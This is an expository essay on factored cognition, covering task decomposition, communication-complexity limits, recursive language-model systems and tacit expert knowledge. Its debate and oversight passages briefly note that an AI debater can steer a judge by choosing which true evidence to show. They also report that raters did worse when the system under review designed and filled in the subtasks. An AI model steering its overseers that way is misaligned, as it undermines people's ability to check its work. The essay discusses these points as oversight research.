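# Tasks that resist decomposition: intuition, tacit knowledge and holistic judgment

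## What it means to split a task into small pieces

Factored cognition is a way of solving a problem by combining many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking. A separate worker, either a person or an AI model, handles each piece and sees only one question, some notes, and the answers to any subquestions the worker has asked. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research group led by Andreas Stuhlmüller. Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that when the steps of reasoning are explicit, people can supervise them as well as the final result.

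Splitting a task into small pieces matters most where nobody can judge the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough of the material to grade someone else's attempt. Waiting to see how things turn out takes years, and grading on a convenient substitute, such as user satisfaction, can lead a system to inflate that measure. The paper therefore proposes splitting the judgment. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, some workers estimate construction costs, others ask which groups of riders each design serves badly, others look for risks, and a person weighs their findings.

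The need has grown since 2018. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs, and that the person checking them is fast becoming the least reliable part of the process.

### How a tree of workers runs

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of a human worker who has fifteen minutes to answer the question "What is 351 × 5019?" She has a page with the question at the top and room for notes. She asks two subquestions, 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019. Each goes to a different worker, who may ask further subquestions. When the answers come back, she adds them and replies with 1,761,669. The questions passed down and the answers passed up form a tree.

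Several rules keep the pieces small. Each worker has a context limit, the most that one worker may read, write or remember while handling a piece. Each page also has a budget of calls to other workers. Whoever asks a subquestion decides how much of the budget it may use, and the amount it uses is subtracted from the total. While a worker waits for an answer, Ought prefers to pause the work and give the page to a new person once the answer arrives. Anything the first person knew but did not write down is lost. This is partly intentional, since the written record then holds all the reasoning that one worker passed to another, but it also causes much of the trouble with intuition.

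As described so far, the tree could not sort a list of a million names, because the list would be too long to give to the first worker. Pointers, which are short references to large objects, solve this problem. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. For example, a worker can ask someone to multiply #1 by #2 without knowing either number, or read the opening sentences of a book and pass on a pointer to the rest.

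Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built much the same device for language models in *Recursive Language Models*. The long text is stored outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The model is given little more than the text's length and first few words, and it writes code that opens slices of the text and calls further models on them. One of their tests requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a text of about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, although the text fitted easily into its context window. The score was 58 with one level of calls to a smaller model and 76 with three levels. Delegation accounts for only part of this improvement, because GPT-5 scored 44 when it could use code to read the variable but could not call other models.

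If the budget grows without limit, the tree becomes HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom has the same help. HCH is an idealization that nobody can build. Paul Christiano proposed it as a precise way to describe what a person would conclude after unlimited careful thought.

Amplification is a practical method related to HCH, in which an agent becomes more capable by delegating subquestions to copies of itself. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, a model then learns to imitate the whole team, copies of that model form the next team, and the process repeats. The split need not be efficient, because the model can still learn from a team of ten copies that does 10% better than one. But their experiments used five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written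 program did all the splitting. They acknowledge that these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### A task that splits completely

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Earlier in 2025, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed with more.

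Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-line recipe: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model's move and the new position were then passed to the next call. The task splits so well because the only history each call needs is the previous move and the current position.

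Splitting was not enough by itself. A worker that errs once in a thousand steps has essentially no chance of getting a million right in a row. So for each step the system kept sampling answers until one of them led every rival by k votes, with k set at 3. Suppose a worker is right with probability p, and suppose pessimistically that all the wrong votes go to the same rival. Then the vote picks the right move with probability

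p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

and the whole run succeeds with that probability raised to the power of the number of steps. For p = 0.999 and k = 3, about one vote in a billion goes wrong and the run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. For p = 0.99 the same margin gives roughly one chance in three, and a margin of four votes brings it back to 99%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Giving each worker several moves at once spoils this, because whole sequences must then match before votes can agree, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per worker.

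The formula assumes that workers err independently, which is not quite true. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its reply tends to ramble or be misformatted. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten once replies passed about 700 tokens. They therefore discarded any reply that was misformatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of trying to repair it, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In each wrong sample reply for that step, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of one peg for the disk at the top. The correct move eventually won the vote, and the system finished all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

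*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an exact condition for splitting a problem. There must be a fixed rule that, given correct answers to the subquestions, combines them into the correct answer to the original question. The rule may reject a split that is valid but too hard to verify. The Tower of Hanoi is a clean case because the rule is simply to write the moves down in order.

However, the models were given the recipe. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is finding a strategy, from execution, and they deliberately tested only execution. In a preliminary follow-up on multiplying large numbers, models also proposed the splits, and with enough voting they solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. That is encouraging, but multiplication already has a well-known split that children learn in school. Meyerson and colleagues think the reach of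 their method depends on whether there are important problems that have no such split, or none that anyone could feasibly discover.

### Why a tree can run any program and still fail

A tree of workers can solve any problem that a computer can solve. Ought shows this by having the tree simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which can run any algorithm by reading and writing one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each worker carries out one step of the machine, for which it needs the machine's current state, the symbol under the reading head and pointers to the neighbouring stretches of tape.

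*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves a sharper version for language models that call themselves. If a computation takes T steps on an input of length n, each call needs to hold only the input plus a number of tokens proportional to log T. An exponentially long computation therefore fits into short contexts. However, the chain of calls may be exponentially deep, and without a store of earlier answers the model may repeat the same work many times. The theorem also doesn't shrink the input, so if a call needs one fact from a long document, someone still has to get that fact into its context.

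Stuhlmüller concluded in 2018 that when a tree of workers fails at a solvable problem, the workers have failed to come up with the right program by composing short tasks, since the tree could have run it. For example, a program that recognizes faces exists, and a tree could run it one multiplication at a time. But the workers would have to write it first, and knowing how to recognize a face does not help them do so. Universality also doesn't guarantee that anyone would notice a failure. Ought warns that every worker can act sensibly on what that worker sees while the whole goes wrong, because nobody sees the big picture.

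### Five ways a task can resist

Three easily confused terms describe the thinking that causes most concern. An intuition is a judgment that a person or model reaches without being able to report the steps. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder shows in performance but cannot fully state. A holistic judgment is an overall verdict formed by considering all the material together. A chess master's sense that a position is lost may be all three, but they don't always occur together. For example, a judge may reach a holistic verdict on a case and then explain it completely.

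A task can resist splitting in at least five ways:

- Too much information must cross between the pieces. Two flatmates, each with a shoebox of receipts, want to know whether they have ever paid the same bill twice. No short summary of one box will settle it. One of them has to go through more or less everything the other has.
- The knowledge cannot be stated. Most people recognize a friend's voice on the phone from a single word, and hardly anyone could write instructions that would let a stranger do it.
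- The knowledge takes long exposure to acquire. Someone who has lived abroad for years catches the jokes at a dinner table. A newcomer with a dictionary and fifteen minutes does not, and neither does a relay of such newcomers. Translation and the exercises halfway through a mathematics textbook raise the same difficulty.
- Nobody knows what to ask. A car makes a noise only on cold mornings. A mechanic could test any part of it in minutes, but which part? At the far end of this kind stands the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose formulas often arrived without any visible path to them.
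- The property belongs to the whole. Each of the four courses at a dinner is excellent, and each is built on cream. A report on any one dish would be favourable, and the meal is still a bad one.

These failures overlap. Asking "which ingredients recur?" would have revealed the repeated cream, so that failure also came partly from not knowing what to ask. Telling them apart is still useful because they need different remedies. A larger context limit helps the flatmates and might save the dinner, but it doesn't help the person who can't describe a voice. Diagnosis is even harder when the workers are models, because a single small step may already contain an intuition that the model cannot report.

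### Producing an answer and checking one

A task may be easy to split when the aim is to check an answer, even if it resists splitting when the aim is to produce one. A hard Sudoku may take a flash of insight to solve, but nine people who have never seen the puzzle can check a filled grid by each taking one row, one column and one box. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) generalizes this example. Finding values that satisfy every item in a long list of logical conditions can be extremely hard, but an AI system can convince a person that such values exist by presenting them. The person can then check every condition, or a crowd can check one each. Overseers need this kind of checking because, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says, an oversight mechanism must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

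Many questions have no such short proof. For these, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes explained that the two systems represent the whole tree of questions and answers internally, while the argument follows one path down it until it reaches something a person can check. If the debaters play well, that single path tests the entire tree. In theory, with enough rounds, a judge who can solve only quick problems can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

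The theory of AI debate covers questions whose answers follow from steps that someone could spell out. People can't easily spell out how they recognize a voice on the phone, so debaters would have little to argue about. If every course of a dinner contains cream, a judge who tastes only one will be misled about the whole meal. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that a debater can make only true statements and still steer the judge's verdict by choosing and framing the evidence.

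Evidence from practice is also mixed. Shi and colleagues tested a form of split checking on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Google's Gemini model broke each question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to human raters. Panels of three raters were 62.5% accurate without this help and 64.5% accurate with it. But on the questions that Gemini itself had got wrong, where an overseer is most useful, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was not randomized, and on one large set of questions Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so those raters were mostly reviewing its answers. The result is evidence against letting the system under review design the subtasks and fill in most of them. It is much weaker evidence about splits that the overseers design themselves.

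## How much information the pieces must exchange

Communication complexity is the number of bits that parties holding different parts of an input must exchange to compute an answer. A first test of whether a task will split is to divide its input between two workers and ask how many bits must pass between them. If a few bits are enough, a tree of workers has a good chance of doing the task. If the number is close to the size of the input, no short report on one half can replace that half.

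### Yao's two-party model

Andrew Yao defined communication complexity in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979). Two people, by custom Alice and Bob, each know half of the input. They can think for as long as they like, and only the bits they send each other are counted. Beforehand they agree on a protocol, which fixes who speaks next and what that person sends, given the speaker's half and everything said so far. Each protocol is measured by the number of bits it uses on its worst possible input, and the complexity of the task is the lowest such number for any protocol. For a yes-or-no question, it is at most the number of bits in one half plus one, because Alice can send Bob her whole half and Bob can send back the answer. It can also be much smaller. To find out whether the sum of two whole numbers is odd, Alice only has to say whether hers is odd, however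 large the numbers are.

A deterministic protocol always sends the same bits on the same input and must always be right. In a randomized protocol, Alice and Bob may toss coins and may be wrong with a small probability, which they can shrink by repeating the protocol. Randomized protocols can need far fewer bits. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a million-bit file and want to know whether the files are identical. A deterministic protocol needs about a million bits. If they can both see the same coin tosses, they can instead use them to pick a random set of positions, and Alice sends one bit to tell Bob whether her file has an odd or an even number of ones there. If the files differ, Bob gets a different answer for his file half the time, so twenty such checks miss a difference about once in a million.

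Rounds also matter. A round is one uninterrupted message, so a report, a follow-up question and a reply make three rounds.

### Counting records and finding a shared one

Suppose records are numbered from one to a million, and Alice and Bob each hold some of them. Bob can find how many records they hold in total, counting duplicates twice, if Alice sends him her count. Twenty bits are enough for that, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Finding whether they hold any number in common is a problem called set disjointness, and a deterministic protocol needs 1,000,001 bits to solve it.

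Chattopadhyay and Pitassi (2010), in *The Story of Set Disjointness*, give a short proof that Alice and Bob need n + 1 bits to find out whether they have any of n possible records in common. The proof uses the cases in which Bob holds exactly the records that Alice lacks. There are 2^n such cases, and the right answer in all of them is "no overlap". Suppose two of these cases led to the same conversation, bit for bit. With three records, Alice might hold 1 and 2 while Bob holds 3 in one case, and Alice might hold 1 and 3 while Bob holds 2 in the other. Now suppose Alice holds 1 and 2, as in the first case, and Bob holds 2, as in the second. What each of them says depends only on their own records and what they have heard, so they have the same conversation and conclude that there is no overlap, although both hold record 2. A swap of this kind works for any two of the cases, so each case needs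 its own conversation. The overlapping inputs need at least one more, and it takes n + 1 bits to tell 2^n + 1 conversations apart.

Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger first proved that randomized protocols still need a number of bits proportional to n, and Razborov later simplified the argument. Razborov's hard inputs start with one secretly chosen number and a random division of the rest into two equal blocks. Alice draws her set from one block plus the chosen number, and Bob draws his from the other block plus the same number. Their sets overlap a quarter of the time, always in the chosen number alone, and neither of them can tell which number that is. Each possible conversation is compatible with some collection of sets for Alice and some collection for Bob. If the conversations are short, some of these collections must be large, and Razborov showed that large collections always contain a fixed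 share of overlapping pairs along with the disjoint ones, so the protocol wrongly declares those overlapping pairs disjoint.

The swap in the first proof also works as a practical check on a split. A worker's report on part A is insufficient if one can find two versions of A that would get the same report but should lead to different final answers for some version of the rest. For example, two contracts might get the same one-page summary but define "affiliate" differently, and a clause in another document might depend on that definition. A cleverer manager at the top of the tree cannot make up for the information missing from the report.

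### Follow-up questions and pointer chasing

Short follow-up questions can greatly reduce how much information the pieces must exchange. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a card index of a million cards, and every card gives the number of a card in the other index. They start at Alice's first card, follow ten references, and want to know whether the last number is odd or even. This problem is called pointer chasing. If they take turns sending the number on the current card, each message takes 20 bits, and both know the answer after ten messages, or about 200 bits.

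Nisan and Wigderson asked what happens when the two have one round fewer than they need. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) reports that a deterministic protocol with only k − 1 rounds for k references needs a number of bits proportional to n − k log n, which for ten references is nearly the size of the whole index. The two can manage with nine rounds if each begins by sending whether each card's number is odd or even. This makes the last message unnecessary, but takes about two million bits instead of 200. *A Tight Lower Bound on Distributed Random Walk Computation* (2011) points out that ten rounds are no better if Bob has to speak first. For this version, *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives an explicit minimum of n/8 bits, here 125,000.

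Randomized protocols need somewhat less communication when the chain is long. Alice and Bob can begin by exchanging the contents of a random sample of 10n/k cards. The path will almost certainly hit one of these cards, which lets them skip a message. Mao and colleagues proved that protocols with k − 1 rounds can't do much better, since they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to n/k + k. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) proves that following k references takes roughly k bits even with no limit on rounds.

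In a tree of workers, a round is a chance to read an answer and ask another question. Suppose an auditor is tracing a suspicious payment. The invoice names a supplier, the supplier's file names a director, and the director owns a second firm. The auditor can find the second firm with three short questions if each one can be written after reading the previous answer. An auditor who must write all the questions in advance has to ask every worker for everything that might matter.

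### What these bounds do not prove

A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, and a lower bound on communication does not make a task impossible. The bound also depends on how the input is divided. A hundred workers could each take ten thousand record numbers, look them up in both halves and report a single bit. Together they would still read two million bits, but no worker would read more than 20,000. So set disjointness, the standard example of a task that requires a lot of communication, is easy for a tree whose workers can look up records in both halves by pointer. The flatmates could likewise sort their receipts by month and compare one month at a time. The bound does rule out having one worker read the first half and write a short note that lets another worker finish from the second.

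Many of the bounds concern the worst case. If Alice's and Bob's sets are independent, large ones almost always overlap, and the answer is in doubt only for sets of around a thousand numbers out of the million. Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck showed that if each half of the input carries m bits of information about the other, randomized protocols need a number of bits proportional to √(n(m + 1)). Ignoring the constant, that is about 1,000 bits for independent halves, 10,000 when m is 100, and a million when m is as large as n. The number of bits needed also depends on how many items each person holds. In *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems*, Sağlam and Tardos give a protocol for two people with k items each, in which the number of bits does not depend on how many different items could exist. With r rounds, it is proportional to k times the result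 of taking the logarithm r times, starting from k. For a thousand receipts each, that is about 10,000 bits with one round and 1,700 with three, again ignoring the constant.

Some problems also require a lot of communication because the answer must be exact. Bob can estimate what share of the million numbers both people hold if Alice tells him which of a thousand randomly chosen numbers she has, and his estimate will usually be within three percentage points. But allowing some error does not always help. Chakrabarti and Regev proved in 2012 that deciding whether two strings agree in slightly more or slightly less than half of their positions still requires exchanging a number of bits proportional to their length.

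Giving the whole task to one worker doesn't avoid the problem either if she has a context limit. If she reads Alice's half and then Bob's, her notes at the halfway point serve as Alice's message. To decide disjointness in one pass, she needs room for about a million bits of notes. If she reads everything ten times, her notes cross between the halves 19 times, and she still needs room for about 53,000 bits. Language models may have a similar bottleneck within a single context. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, cite research that links the models' decline on long inputs to attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, because it can carry only a bounded amount. Related arguments show limits on what workers can report about an image when each sees one patch, and on what a learner with a small memory can learn.

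### Bounds for teams of language models

An early application to language models concerned function composition, which means using the result of one lookup to make another, as in finding the mother of someone's boss. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in 2024 that a single transformer layer, the repeating building block of most language models, cannot do this reliably once the lists of facts are long enough. Mao and colleagues list this work among the applications of pointer chasing. The result only weakly constrains current models, which stack many layers and write out intermediate steps.

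Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied teams in which w transformer agents each receive an equal share of an input of length N and send one another short messages. They worked out the number of messages and the number of steps that have to happen one after another, which roughly determines the waiting time. Constant factors aside, the costs are:

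| Task | Messages | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one entry in a long list | a fixed number | a fixed number |
| Track a state through a series of changes | w | N/w + log w |
| Follow a chain of k facts | k | k |

For the first task, every agent searches its own share, and the one that finds the entry reports it. The second includes deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. With 10,000 digits, 100 agents need about 107 sequential steps instead of 10,000, and they exchange about 100 messages. The third is pointer chasing with more agents. In the worst case, each fact is held by a different agent from the previous one, and adding agents saves no time.

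A team does at least as much total work as a single agent, up to a constant factor, because one agent can do each member's work in turn. Voting cannot replace communication. If each agent reads the whole string, reasons for only about log N steps, and votes on whether the number of ones is odd, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with a power of N. A team that exchanges partial results needs N agents and gets the exact answer.

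Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these protocols on two Llama models. When the task was to find a planted sentence, splitting the document among agents kept accuracy steady as the document grew, while accuracy fell when every agent read all of it and the group voted. Passing partial results up a tree was the best method for counting ones. On chains of facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary", asking one question at a time generally beat voting, and by more on longer chains. At four links, the shortest chain tested, voting sometimes did better, probably because each extra round is another chance to make a mistake. The experimenters programmed the protocols, so the agents did not have to discover them.

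### Estimating the loss on real documents

Nobody can calculate how many bits must cross between two chapters of a novel. But it is possible to ask where a split loses accuracy. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, consider workers who each read one chunk of a text and send a report in a fixed format to a manager. They write the system's score, as a share of the ideal score, as a product of three ratios:

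- Task fidelity is the score that the best possible manager would get from perfect reports in that format, divided by the ideal score.
- Aggregator fidelity is the score of the actual manager on perfect reports, divided by the score of the best possible manager on the same reports.
- Model fidelity is the actual manager's score on the workers' real reports, divided by its score on perfect ones.

With ratios of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system would reach 68% of the ideal score. Low task fidelity is the practical counterpart of a communication bound, because better workers and a better manager don't raise it. A better report format can. For example, the task might be to find the second smallest number overall when one chunk contains 3, 50 and 90 and another contains 4, 60 and 70. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives 50 and 60 but not the right answer,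 4. Xu and colleagues used a planning model to write the instructions, which had each worker return the two smallest numbers instead.

They then tried chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens on texts of 128,000 tokens. Chunk size hardly mattered for looking up a value. For finding the k-th smallest number, answering questions and summarizing, splitting beat reading the whole text at once. Splitting failed on inferring a character's identity from a long dialogue, where clues in different chunks depend on one another. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made little difference overall. The three ratios can't be observed directly, so the diagnosis for the dialogue task rests on comparing split runs with whole-text runs, and weak workers could account for some of the loss.

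The same experiments suggest running a small trial before committing to a split. Xu and colleagues tested each candidate chunk size on a handful of documents and compared the winner with the result of an exhaustive search. For Llama 70B on one question-answering task, testing three documents per size led to a poor choice, which scored 0.55, while testing five led to the best size, which scored 0.63.

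Their models date from 2024, so the lengths at which splitting helped are out of date, but newer results still depend on the task. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports tests in which GPT-5.4 read whole documents. On a benchmark made up largely of retrieval tasks, it scored about 0.95 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. On OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every entry, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.48 over the same range.

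### Trees and chains

Sandlund trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to split tasks itself. One of its two tools reads a stretch of the document, and the other gives a subtask to a fresh copy of the model. No copy may hold more than 8,000 tokens. Models without this training used the tools badly. Claude Opus 4.6 created huge trees of copies, which cost $300 for 100 questions, and then overcounted.

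The training examples teach two main patterns. Sandlund uses tree reduction when order does not matter. Each copy halves its stretch and delegates both halves until the pieces are small enough to read, and the copies then merge the results on the way back up. In sequential folding, used when order matters, each copy reads the next slice, updates a running note and passes the note on with the rest of the document. If a cut falls in the middle of an item, the copy that has the start of the item reads on to its end.

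A task does not need a chain just because order matters, however. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use a tree to track a state through an ordered series of changes. If a ball is under one of three cups and several workers each watch one stretch of the swaps, a worker who does not know where the ball started can still report where each cup ended up. There are only six possible reports, and two neighbouring ones combine into one for the longer stretch. But reports can get large when there are many possible states. With a thousand states, a chain passes on only the current one, which takes 10 bits, while a report that covers every possible starting state can take 10,000 bits. A chain therefore suits tasks with many possible states, but it needs many hand-offs in a row. If each hand-off has a 1% chance of error, forty in a row are all correct only about two times in three.

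Sandlund's results show both weaknesses. The trained model found planted sentences every time, even in documents of 320,000 tokens. On the order-dependent task of tracking variables, its score was perfect up to 40,000 tokens but fell to 0.64 at 320,000. Its score for listing the most common words fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18, because the model chose a merging method that discards information. A word can be among the most common in a document without being a top word in any one section, so workers that report only their top words discard counts needed at the top of the tree. On OOLONG, Sandlund describes the model as equal to GPT-5.4 for documents of more than 40,000 tokens. The trained model was slightly ahead at 80,000, nine points behind at 160,000 and about level at 320,000, but with only 30 questions at each length, these differences are weak evidence that either model is better.

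Recursive Language Models, which split a stored text by writing code, let the model choose the pattern, and the choice matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method with GPT-5.2 on reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, the overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6, but the mathematics score fell from 26 to 5.6. When the prompt included hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score was 32 and the overall score was 65.6.

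More levels of calls allow more follow-up questions, which helped GPT-5 compare pairs of entries, but they also multiply mistakes. The OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, dropped from 48 to 26 when Zhang and colleagues allowed a second level, which they blame on errors in its code that spread through the calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) found the same pattern with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks, but a second lowered accuracy. In one comparison, the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5.

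Specifying exactly what information workers must exchange can help. Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave agents packages of instructions for long tasks. They compared loading the instructions into the main agent's context with handing the job to a subagent that sees only its own instructions and input. With the original packages, which rarely specified inputs and outputs, loading worked as well or better for every model. With new packages that did specify them, subagents did better, although they used more tokens in total. But the researchers derived the new packages from successful runs on the same tasks, so the information that had to be exchanged was already known.

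Withholding information can even help in training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared a model that keeps all its written reasoning in context with one that solves each subproblem in a fresh context and returns only the answer. Given enough data, the two did equally well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate. One cause was that an inner step had left a value in context that happened to equal the final answer throughout training, so the first model could learn to copy it instead of working out the answer. The fresh context hides that value. Hiding information is only safe if the answer to a subproblem depends on nothing outside its own description, and the swap test can show when the answer depends on something else.

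## Getting an expert's knowledge out by asking

Alice's half of the input was already a string of bits, so in the worst case she could send Bob all of it. A nurse who senses that a newborn is falling ill doesn't have her knowledge written out like that, and how much of it a questioner can get from her depends partly on what they ask. Experts tend to give thin or wrong answers when asked for the rules they follow, but they can often say a good deal more when asked about one particular night at work.

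### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first consults a rule and then applies it. On that view, a good cook works from a recipe in her head. But people can follow a recipe well or badly, so following one is also an intelligent action and would need a further recipe, and so on without end. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, concludes that people must be able to use at least some skills without guidance. Written instructions for a worker have the same limit. The recipe for the Towers of Hanoi told each model call which disk to move, but the model already had to be able to follow a recipe.

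Michael Polanyi claimed that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. Gigerenzer (2023) notes in *We Know More Than We Can Tell* that a native English speaker hears at once that "I could not agree to you" is wrong, but may have no idea which rule it breaks.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) and later writings that beginners follow rules but gradually stop relying on them as they practice. In their account, experience changes the connections between neurons until the expert responds suitably to a familiar situation without looking up a stored rule. They criticized rule-based programs partly because an expert pressed for rules gives the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. The Dreyfuses accepted that experts deliberate when a situation is unusual, but critics such as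 Barbara Montero reply that experts also plan and monitor themselves in ordinary cases. Both views support questioning experts about hard cases, where at least some of the thinking was conscious.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defend the opposite view, intellectualism, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows of a particular method that it is a way to ride one. They restate Ryle's regress with two premises: whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it, and whoever uses knowledge of a fact contemplates that fact. If knowing how is knowledge of a fact, then every action requires an act of contemplation, which requires another, and so on. They reply that no single reading makes both premises true. Only intentional actions plausibly draw on know-how, since people digest food without knowing how to. But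 contemplating a fact need not be intentional. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that knobs open doors without deliberately considering it, so the regress does not start.

*Problems with Intellectualism* argues that intellectualists who appeal to automatic mechanisms at this point lack an adequate account of skilled action. Mosdell, in *Work's Role in Learning How*, raises a different difficulty. Intellectualists say that people can learn some facts about skateboarding only by practising. But if the mind turns facts into abilities automatically, as a computer runs whatever program it receives, being told the facts should be enough. If practice has to build the machinery that makes the facts usable, the learner has acquired something besides facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* objects that much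 of this debate misreads Ryle, who used "knowing how" and "knowing that" as technical terms, not as names for two states of mind.

Someone deciding whether to split a task doesn't need to settle whether all skill is knowledge of facts. Even if it is, some of those facts may be useless to a person who has only read them. An expert who can't explain a skill may still be following a rule that can be stated. Baseball outfielders, for example, catch high balls without being fully aware of how they do it. Researchers worked out that a fielder can watch the ball and adjust his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, and Gigerenzer notes that coaches can now teach this rule to novices.

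### What stands in the way of telling

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it:

- Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so. The holder may be keeping a secret, may assume that everyone knows, or may not realize what the other person lacks.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain. Polanyi gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle: for a given lean, steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A machine could use that rule, but no cyclist can apply it in the saddle.
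- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in one. Riding in traffic requires knowing what a driver's glance means, which differs between cities and changes over time.

An interviewer can draw out relational knowledge if they hit on the right questions. Asking recovers much less somatic knowledge, although measuring what experts do may succeed where their own accounts fail, as it did with the outfielders. Interviews about collective knowledge provide examples of what people do at the time of the interview, but a newcomer still has to judge how the next case resembles them.

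Collins had seen the difficulty when he visited British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that no laboratory had succeeded by using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one, though such contact did not guarantee success. Go-betweens who had not built one were no help.

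Rivalry explains part of this. Some scientists answered visitors' questions and volunteered nothing else. But the builders also didn't realize that some of what they knew was important. For example, the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short, and early builders had kept it short without knowing that it mattered. No visitor could have learned this by asking them what mattered. Collins studied only a small group of laboratories, but they were in a similar position to workers in a tree, who exchange only text.

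### What people get wrong about their own decisions

An expert may also give a confident answer that is false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each one rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%). Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

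In another of their studies, students memorized pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all such pairs, the share of target answers doubled from about 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students rarely mentioned the words they had learned, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices from common beliefs about what causes such choices, which an outsider could do equally well.

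These were trivial choices by people with no special skill. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) looked at a skill as people acquired it. Their participants ran a simulated sugar factory, setting the size of the workforce on each turn and trying to keep output at 9,000 tons. The hidden rule was

output = 2 × workforce − previous output,

with output in thousands of tons, workforce in hundreds, and a small random error added. The rule defeats the obvious strategy. If output starts at 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers and keeps them, output jumps to 12,000, falls back to 6,000 and goes on swinging, apart from the random error.

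With practice, participants became better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction helped with both only when participants also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. People who controlled the factory better tended to answer the questions worse, so choosing the most fluent explainer as the expert could be a mistake.

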